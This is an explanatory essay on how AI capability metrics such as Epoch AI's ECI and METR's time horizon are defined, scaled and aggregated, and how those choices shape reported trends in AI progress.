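# Choosing a metric for AI capability: how definitions, scoring and aggregation shape the trend

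## What a capability metric is, and why the shape of its trend matters

A capability metric is a rule that turns an AI model's performance on a set of tasks into a number. Researchers use these numbers to compare models of the same generation and, by plotting them against release dates, to describe how fast AI is improving. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and use computer tools to carry out longer tasks. Unlike weight and temperature, capability has no agreed unit, and different metrics produce trends of different shapes.

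Most capability metrics start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's raw score is the share of tasks it gets right. For example, a model that solves 60 of 200 programming problems has a raw score of 30%. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer separates better models from worse ones (researchers call this saturation), and someone has to write a harder one. Tracking capability over several years therefore requires a metric that stays useful after any single benchmark saturates.

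### Two charts of the same years

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes one such metric, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is a single number for each model, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes another, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model has an estimated 50% chance of success.

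Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, the best ECI score has climbed in a straight line at 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The time horizon climbs quite differently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put its doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023. Drawn on ordinary graph paper, that curve hugs the bottom of the chart for years and then turns sharply upwards. Yet the two charts cover largely the same models. Five that appear on both, three from OpenAI and two (the Claude models) from Anthropic, look like this:

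| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 |

The horizons are METR's estimates from January 2026. METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, records a correction to the statistical fit that March, so the current values differ somewhat.

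In the nearly two years from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ECI rose by 15.6 points and the time horizon by about 57 minutes. In the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the ECI rose by 8.2 points and the time horizon by 260 minutes. The monthly pace of progress therefore rose by about a third as measured by the ECI, but twelvefold as measured by the time horizon. Measurement error is large in both metrics (METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes), but it does not explain a disagreement of this size.

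People usually read both charts by their frontier trend, which is the best score any model has reached so far, plotted over time. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg plots METR's data this way, as a running maximum by release date. A running maximum never falls, and models that don't set a record don't affect it. Which models set records depends on the metric. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in METR's January release, but it never led the ECI, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days before Opus 4.5, had scored 153.1.

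Poleg's chart also uses a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from one minute to two takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two. Anything that doubles at regular intervals becomes a straight line, and the steepness of the line gives the doubling time. On such an axis the two metrics come much closer together. GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 4.1 doublings of the time horizon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.4, so the earlier stretch is now 1.7 times the later one; on the ECI it is 1.9 times. Epoch AI observed something similar when it launched the index: a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. (The five models in the table give a figure nearer 4.)

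So the data behind the charts are broadly compatible. The choice of axis is open to dispute, because an equal step in capability could mean an equal number of minutes, an equal number of doublings, or neither.

The contrast has lasted through 2026. Claude Fable 5 raised the ECI frontier to 162.5 in June, close to the straight-line projection. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months.

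### Order, equal steps and true multiples

The standard vocabulary for this kind of dispute comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales by what one can conclude from their numbers in *On the theory of scales of measurement* (1946). The lowest type, nominal, only labels things, like the numbers on players' shirts. The other three matter here, and temperature illustrates all of them.

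A person who dips a hand into three bowls of water can sort them into cold, warm and hot. This is an ordinal scale, which gives the order but not the size of the gaps. Celsius is an interval scale because its steps are equal, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But water at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as water at 10, because zero on that scale is only the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is no longer two. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, which gives multiples a physical meaning. On that scale the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, a difference of 3.5%.

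We can test which type of scale a claim needs by rescaling the values and checking whether the claim still holds. Multiplying every value by a positive constant, *x* → *ax*, preserves multiples. Adding a constant as well, *x* → *ax* + *b*, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes multiples but preserves the ratio of gaps, (*x*₃ − *x*₂)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Other order-preserving rescalings, such as taking the logarithm of METR's minutes, keep every model's rank but can stretch or compress the gaps. If such a rescaling can change whether a claim about AI is true, a ranking of models cannot support that claim.

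To say that model A is better than model B, we need only the order of their scores. GPT-5 scores higher than o3 on the ECI and has a longer time horizon. The choice of axis can't change a ranking, so GPT-5 stays ahead whether the time horizon is plotted in minutes or in logarithms of minutes. Noise can still make a ranking uncertain, as it does for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the ECI.

To say that progress sped up is to compare gains at different points on a scale, so the scale must have equal intervals. Epoch AI made such a claim when it found that the ECI frontier had moved at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The claim holds only if a point in the 120s represents as much improvement as a point in the 140s. Epoch AI maintains that it does, at least in theory, so that a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch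 AI also cited a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. That figure compares rates of doubling, which is valid only if each doubling counts as an equal step, whereas the horizon measured in minutes has been speeding up all along.

The ECI has no true zero, so it cannot show that one model is twice as capable as another. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150, and describes absolute values as meaningless by themselves. These scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scale also has no point that marks the standard of a competent employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff.

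Time horizons can be compared as ratios, since time has a true zero and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. But METR's data don't support the assumption that capability is proportional to task length, and people have mistaken a doubling in task length for a doubling in capability. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that MIT Technology Review said METR's original plot was often misinterpreted. For example, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (Coast FM, 2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, when it was the length of the tasks that had doubled.

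Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

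The same mistake is easy to make with raw scores. A score of 60% means twice as many tasks solved as a score of 30%, but it doesn't necessarily mean twice the ability, or any other particular multiple of it. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later table in which Stevens lists raw scores as ordinal, alongside the hardness of minerals.

Stevens's scheme has critics. According to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*, the geographer Nicholas Chrisman counted nine levels of measurement to Stevens's four. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use the terms to guide statistical work ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later data analysis. The scale type also depends on the question as well as the numbers. METR's minutes form a ratio scale for how long the tasks are, but perhaps only an ordinal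 one for how capable the model is. The change-of-units test still works because it is applied to a particular claim rather than to the data alone.

### Linear, exponential and sigmoid growth

Arguments about AI progress often refer to linear and exponential growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40, 50. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. In that second series, each new term exceeds the sum of all the terms before it, which is why recent growth looks dramatic on a chart of an exponential trend. The time horizon rose by 199 minutes in the seven months from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 121 minutes in the whole history of AI up to o3.

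Sigmoid growth is S-shaped. It starts slowly, steepens, and then flattens towards a ceiling, as in the series 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, 98. The first four terms grow by a factor of between 2.2 and 2.6 at each step, so anyone who saw only those would reasonably call the series exponential. METR says it did not fit a sigmoid to its own data partly because, with only the left-hand side of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. It had also seen no sign of a slowdown that would show where the ceiling was.

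An order-preserving rescaling can turn any of these three shapes into any other. For example, the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 grow exponentially, but their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which form a straight line. The claim that AI progress is exponential is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the metric and its scale.

### Who relies on the shape

Forecasters rely most directly on the shape of a capability trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revised estimates of when AI will match people across most intellectual work partly because of METR's doubling time, which Greenblatt put at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. There is good reason to rely on the slope rather than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through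 the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a logarithmic axis, such an error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

Opponents of these forecasts dispute both the level and the slope of the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures from inside two AI companies. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. If the gap stayed constant, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about a year and a half, at one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which is a more serious problem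 because it would mean that real work follows a flatter trend than the benchmark tasks and that the extrapolation gets worse every month.

Policymakers have a different problem, which is delay. Suppose a rule takes two years from first draft to entry into force. If time horizons double every seven months, models will by then manage tasks about 11 times as long as when drafting began; at 3.6 months per doubling, about 100 times as long. If the curve is a sigmoid near its ceiling, they will manage much the same tasks as before. On its recent trend, ECI would rise 28 points over those two years, but a legislator can learn very little from that number until someone ties points to things that models can do.

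AI developers have begun to include the shape of capability trends in their risk assessments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that automated research is a plausible cause. Testing whether progress is twice as fast requires a scale with equal intervals, though not a true zero, and the result depends on which intervals are treated as equal. Measured in minutes of time horizon, a steady doubling every 131 days would pass such a test almost three times a year with no change in the trend, whereas a straight line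 on the ECI would never pass it.

METR's staff applied the test with an internal version of the ECI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that they concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The bottom of that interval is well short of the threshold, though Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so much of the public case rests on the slope of the internal index.

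## Why "general text capability" does not name a single quantity

People who say that AI is getting better usually mean something like general text capability, which is how well a model does all the things that people do with text, from fixing a program to summarising a contract. Plotting this capability against release dates requires turning it into a number, and there are many reasonable ways to do so. Different methods can rank models differently, and even when the rankings match, the curves can have different shapes.

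### Operational definitions

An operational definition explains a concept by specifying how to measure it. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, whose interest in it was practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones. AI researchers similarly need new measures when a benchmark saturates.

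In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. The main example was length. We can measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler, but to measure the distance to the Moon we have to time light's round trip. Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, these are two concepts and should have two names. Scientists may use one name for both as long as the two methods give the same numbers wherever both work.

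Psychologists took up the idea, and Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes the version students learn. Nobody can measure anger directly, so a researcher measures loudness of voice or blood pressure instead. A quiet person with high blood pressure is angry by one definition and calm by the other.

General text capability leaves even more room for disagreement. At least five decisions are open, and the two tests below, both invented for illustration, make them differently:

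| Decision | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Programming problems and exam questions | Letters, summaries and translations |
| In what proportions | Every task counts the same | Common requests count more |
| Tools and budget | No tools, one attempt | Web search and $10 of computing per task |
| Marking | A program checks the answer | People choose the better of two answers |
| Units | Share of tasks solved | Odds of winning a comparison |

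Both tests are reasonable, and a model could come first on one and fifth on the other. The budget alone can make a large difference, because a model that fails a programming problem on its first attempt may solve it once it can run its code and read the error messages.

Under Bridgman's strict rule, each test would define its own concept. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would then have endless concepts of length and temperature, and no simple account of nature. In AI, we could discuss progress on individual tests, but not progress in general. Anyone who wants a single number has to combine different kinds of task, which means choosing weights and units.

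### Weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose that two models take a test with a coding part and a language part, and that we try two ways of weighting the parts:

| Model | Coding | Language | Average at 50/50 | Average at 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 60.5 |

Model A is ahead if the two parts count equally, and model B is ahead if coding counts for 30% and language for 70%. If *w* is the weight on coding, the models tie when 80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 50*w* + 65(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 5/11, or about 45%. Neither model has the higher overall score until someone chooses a weight.

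If A had beaten B in both parts, no positive weights could have put B ahead. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when each model is better at something. Such cases are less common because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but they do occur among the best models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, led on different metrics.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how we divide up the tasks. Suppose we split coding into "writing code" and "fixing code", and both models score the same in each as they did in coding overall. There are now three equally weighted parts, two of them coding, and A's lead grows from 2.5 points to 11.7. If we split language in two instead, B leads by 6.7 points.

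A specific purpose would settle how to weight the tasks. A software company can weight them by how often its engineers do them, and a translation agency can do the same for its translators and get quite different weights. A measure of "general" capability has no such purpose, so it lacks the best reason for preferring one set of weights to another.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should measure generality rather than intelligence, because generality doesn't require any hidden trait inside the model. They define generality as *E*(*M*) = 𝔼<sub>*t*∼*Q*</sub>[*f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*t*)], the average of model *M*'s scores *f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*t*) on tasks *t* drawn from a probability distribution *Q*. The result therefore depends on *Q*, which someone has to choose.

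Dhar and colleagues recognise that a plain average "changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks". They instead order tasks by difficulty and measure how a model's successes are spread across that scale. A model that succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly counts as more general than one with scattered successes. But they require only that difficulty rises with the resources a task needs, so their method replaces a choice of task weights with a choice of units for difficulty. Stretching the hard end of the scale changes the spreads, and can change which of two models counts as more general.

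### Units can give a trend any rising shape

Suppose that the best score rises from 1 to 5 over five years. We can replace each score *x* with 2<sup>*x*</sup>, or with 1/(1 + *e*<sup>3−*x*</sup>), without changing the order of any two models:

| Year | *x* | 2<sup>*x*</sup> | 1/(1 + *e*<sup>3−*x*</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.73 |
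| 5 | 5 | 32 | 0.88 |

The first column of scores rises linearly, the second exponentially, and the third along an S-curve. More generally, an order-preserving rescaling can turn any strictly rising series into any other strictly rising series of the same length.

Let the observed scores be *a*₁ < *a*₂ < … < *a*ₙ, and let *b*₁ < *b*₂ < … < *b*ₙ be the shape we want. Plot the points (*a*₁, *b*₁), (*a*₂, *b*₂) and so on, and join neighbouring points with straight lines. Between *a*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ₊₁, the rescaling is

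*f*(*x*) = *b*ᵢ + (*x* − *a*ᵢ)(*b*ᵢ₊₁ − *b*ᵢ)/(*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ).

Both differences in the fraction are positive, so every piece slopes upwards. Beyond the two ends, we can extend the function *f* with any upward-sloping line. Then *f* rises everywhere, so it keeps the order of all models, including those not in the series. It also sends each *a*ᵢ to *b*ᵢ, as required. The corners where the lines meet don't matter, since we could use a smooth rising curve through the same points.

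Plotting the time horizons of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 against their ECI scores and joining the points with straight lines gives a rescaling that converts ECI to minutes exactly for these four models. A model halfway between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and o3 (121 minutes) on the ECI, for example, would have a horizon of 90.5 minutes. The method fails for Claude Opus 4.5, which has the same ECI as GPT-5 but a longer horizon. No rescaling can convert one ECI score into two different horizons, so the two metrics differ in more than their units.

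Rescaling a finished score never changes a ranking, but rescaling the parts before combining them can. If we average the logarithms of model A's and model B's scores with equal weights, instead of averaging the scores themselves, we are in effect comparing √(80 × 40) = 56.6 with √(50 × 65) = 57.0, and B moves slightly ahead of A.

The proof leaves open whether some scales are better than others. To defend one shape over another, we need a reason beyond the ranking to treat certain gaps as equal.

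### From a score to what people care about

A benchmark already has units, tasks solved, which may be one reason people read gaps between scores as gaps in capability. That reading requires two inferences. We first infer from the score how good the model is at the kind of task on the test, and then infer from that how good it is at the capability we wanted to know about.

A swimming pool might time applicants for a lifeguard job over 100 metres. The first step, from recorded time to swimming speed, is very secure because a stopwatch measures speed almost perfectly. The second, from swimming speed to skill as a lifeguard, is much weaker. A faster swimmer is probably a better lifeguard, other things being equal, but one who swims twice as fast is not twice as good at the job, which also requires noticing that someone is in trouble. A ranking can still hold when a step is this loose, but differences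 and ratios between scores are meaningful only if both steps are close to exact.

AI benchmarks often have trouble with the first step as well, because the choice of tasks can stretch or compress the scale. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 300 mathematics problems depend on the same trick. A model that learns the trick gains 20 percentage points at once, which looks like a leap in mathematical ability. If only three problems had depended on it, the same improvement would have added 1 point. Equal gains in capability can therefore produce very different gains in score. We could correct for this if we knew how much capability each problem represented, but that is the quantity we were trying to measure.

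There may not be a single underlying quantity to measure. A model with excellent logic and a poor memory is not obviously more or less capable than one with the opposite profile. Adding benchmarks does not necessarily help, because designers tend to favour similar tasks at the same time, so the benchmarks have similar distortions that don't cancel out.

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The question makes sense only if the ability is more than the test score. If "mathematical ability" simply meant the score on a certain exam, the exam would be valid by definition. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that, in practice, users care whether a system can do mathematics because they may rely on it to file taxes or price insurance.

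A test can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on things unrelated to that construct. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes this distinction from psychology. A test of text capability made up entirely of short questions has the first fault, because it leaves out work with long documents. If it marks correct answers as wrong because of their formatting, it also has the second. Professional exams are another example of the first fault. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions.

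It is difficult to check for either fault if nobody has defined the construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) distinguishes the background concept, the loose everyday idea, from the systematised concept, an explicit account of what the idea includes. Designers should write the systematised concept before they build the test, but computer scientists mostly haven't. "General text capability" is a background concept, and most attempts to measure it skip the systematised concept and go straight to a set of questions.

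A benchmark's label is not a reliable guide to what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Among the capability benchmarks, pairs with different labels ranked the models as similarly as pairs with the same label. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different things, two reasoning benchmarks should agree more with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. The result casts doubt on the separate labels, though a single general ability behind all the scores would also produce it.

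Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks should aim for generality. Raji and colleagues, quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, call the idea of a general-purpose benchmark "ultimately dangerous and deceptive", partly because it hides the subjective choices behind the data. They hold that only well-specified tasks can have faithful benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* is more sympathetic, arguing that people use language models for a huge variety of tasks and can't test each one separately, so a broad score is useful if it gives reliable evidence about many of them. This is a reasonable defence of using broad scores for prediction, but it does not show that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

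### Rough comparisons and disagreeing thermometers

The argument so far may seem too strong, because health is also vague and has no agreed unit, yet we can compare differences in health as well as rank people by it. The gap between an Olympic rower and a patient in intensive care is clearly larger than the gap between two Olympic rowers. If we can make similar judgements about AI capability, we can rule out rescalings that contradict them.

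Even a rough judgement about which gains were larger can rule out one of the three scales. Suppose everyone agrees that, in the five-year series, models improved more between years 1 and 3 than between years 3 and 4. The linear scale fits this judgement, with gains of 2 and 1, and so does the S-shaped scale, with gains of 0.38 and 0.23. On the exponential scale the gains are 6 and 8, so we can reject it.

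It does not settle the choice between the other two, however, and finer judgements are harder to make. Few people have a clear sense of whether a 5-point gain in the ECI's 120s is equal to one in its 140s, and those who do may disagree. Rough comparisons can rule out absurd scales, but disputes about AI progress are mostly about which plausible scale to use.

The history of temperature offers a more hopeful reply, since temperature was once in a similar state. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, reproduces readings from three thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water:

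| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

While the mercury thermometer rises in equal steps of 25 degrees, the water thermometer rises by 5, then 21, 31 and 43. Someone who owned only a water thermometer would conclude that the warming was speeding up. There was also no easy way to find out which thermometer was right, because checking that mercury expands evenly with temperature requires already knowing the temperature.

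Physicists got out of this circle gradually. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes how Henri Victor Regnault looked for the type of thermometer that behaved most consistently, because one situation should not have several temperatures. Consistency was not proof, since there was always another condition to vary. Independent methods provided other evidence. In 1837, Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which converts heat into an electric current, to put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5°C. According to NYU, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that figure. Eventually the theory of gases gave physicists a reason to prefer gas thermometers, because it relates the behaviour of an ideal gas linearly to absolute temperature. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start with imperfect instruments,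 use them to develop better ones, and then correct the originals.

AI researchers could copy parts of what worked for thermometry. For instance, they could build two benchmarks to the same recipe with different tasks, and check whether both give the same gaps between models as well as the same order. But thermometry had advantages that AI lacks. Freezing and boiling water gave every thermometer two fixed points, and capability has no agreed equivalent. Mercury and alcohol thermometers also disagreed by only a few degrees, whereas one AI metric can show a linear trend while another shows an exponential one. And heat does not depend on who makes the thermometers, but benchmark results depend partly on the designers, who choose tasks that will separate current models. Thermometry's success is a good reason to keep working on AI metrics, but it gives us no reason to trust that equal intervals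 on any existing metric represent equal differences in capability.

### A universal definition and its reference machine

Theory eventually helped with temperature, so perhaps a sufficiently general theory could define capability without arbitrary choices. The best-known attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. After reviewing dozens of definitions, they describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives feedback, and an environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other situation that gives rewards. Their formula is

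Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

Here π is the agent, and *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. The sum covers *E*, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Since there are infinitely many, they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

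The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one complicated environment. A crude learning program that can pick up basic patterns anywhere scores higher. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, since no program can compute *K* in general, but Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition rather than a practical test.

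"Shortest program" is ambiguous because a program's length depends on the reference machine, an idealised computer that plays much the same role as a programming language. A chess program takes many lines in most languages but only one in a language with a built-in chess command.

For example, suppose we reuse models A and B, with coding and language as the only two environments. A earns rewards of 0.8 in coding and 0.4 in language, and B earns 0.5 and 0.65. If the coding environment takes 3 bits on one machine and the language environment takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and A leads by 0.113 to 0.083. On a machine with the lengths swapped, B leads by 0.097 to 0.075.

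Any reference machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines changes *K* by no more than the translator's length. Each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, so a 20-bit translator can change the weight about a millionfold, even though 20 bits hardly matter for a program a million bits long. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple.

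Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how heavily the score can depend on the choice of weights. They consider an environment in which an agent's first action determines whether it receives full reward forever or none. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, any agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and any agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. They also prove that every policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some permissible weighting. They conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

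These weightings are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard the machines behind them as unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One proposal is to allow only machines that need a short translator to or from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that many researchers still see the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory the weights come from.

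The appeal to simplicity is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though nearly all environments are more complex. On an ordinary reference machine, any task that involves English takes far more than 100 bits to specify, so a model's skill with text would barely affect its universal intelligence score. A machine with English built in would give text more weight, but choosing that machine would amount to choosing the weights by hand.

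## How one benchmark turns steady progress into an S-shaped curve

A single benchmark's designers have already decided which tasks to include and how much each one counts, but the raw scores of successive models still tend to follow an S-curve. The choice of tasks alone can produce this shape, even if the models improve at a steady pace.

### The spread of task difficulty

Suppose we can place tasks and models on one scale of difficulty, and that a model solves every task up to its own level and none above it. The raw score of a model at level *c* is then

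*F*(*c*) = (number of tasks at or below level *c*) / (total number of tasks).

If the best model gains one level a year, the score rises each year by the share of tasks at the new level. The curve is therefore a running total of the tasks, counted from easiest to hardest. Here are three benchmarks of 100 tasks each, with the tasks spread differently over five levels:

| Year and level | Middle-heavy: tasks | Score | Even: tasks | Score | Top-heavy: tasks | Score |
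|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 20 | 20% | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 20 | 40% | 10 | 15% |
| 3 | 50 | 75% | 20 | 60% | 15 | 30% |
| 4 | 20 | 95% | 20 | 80% | 25 | 55% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 20 | 100% | 45 | 100% |

The models are the same in all three cases, but only the even benchmark gives a straight line. Someone who plots the middle-heavy benchmark will report a breakthrough in year 3 and a near standstill by year 5. On the top-heavy benchmark, the yearly gain grows from 5 points to 45, which looks like acceleration.

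A benchmark's questions can easily cluster around one level of difficulty without its designers intending it. For example, if every question has to suit a graduate exam, most will be about equally hard, with a few easier or harder.

Real models don't have a sharp cut-off in difficulty. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) compares two Gemini 3 models on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. One solved about 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 20% of those in the hardest tier, while the other solved 60% and 5%, so no single order of difficulty fits both models.

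A more realistic assumption is that a model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get harder. The raw score is then the average chance over all tasks, and S-curves become more common. For example, the score on 100 equally hard tasks would follow an S-curve instead of the single jump from 0% to 100% that a sharp cut-off produces. Even the straight line in the table bends at both ends. All-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a nearly finished task, can bend the curve further.

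The data that Epoch AI used for an early version of the ECI contain a good example. These six models are 4 to 6 ECI points apart, and the scores are for OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | ECI (early version) | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 134.7 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.7 | 66% |
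| o3 | 144.3 | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 149.6 | 91% |

Roughly equal steps on the ECI give gains of 6, 24, 35, 18 and 7 percentage points. Other models fit this pattern less closely. Three with an ECI of about 136 scored 22%, 38% and 51%. The evidence is also partly circular, because Epoch AI assumes an S-curve for each benchmark when it estimates the ECI. The table illustrates the mechanism but can't prove that capability rose in equal steps.

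### Guessing and faulty questions

Few benchmarks use the whole range from 0% to 100%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, offers four answers per question, so random guessing scores 25%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the other end of the range at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If *g* is the floor and *u* is the ceiling, the raw score is

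*s* = *g* + (*u* − *g*)*F*(*c*).

We can solve this for *F*(*c*), the share of sound questions that a model can really answer:

| Model | MMLU raw score | Share of sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% | 11% |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 95% |

GPT-3's raw score is only a third higher than GPT-2's, but it can answer two and a half times as many questions. Near the top of the scale, GPT-4.1 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4, but the share of sound questions the model couldn't answer fell by half. The correction is approximate because it assumes that a model that knows the subject is always marked wrong on faulty questions.

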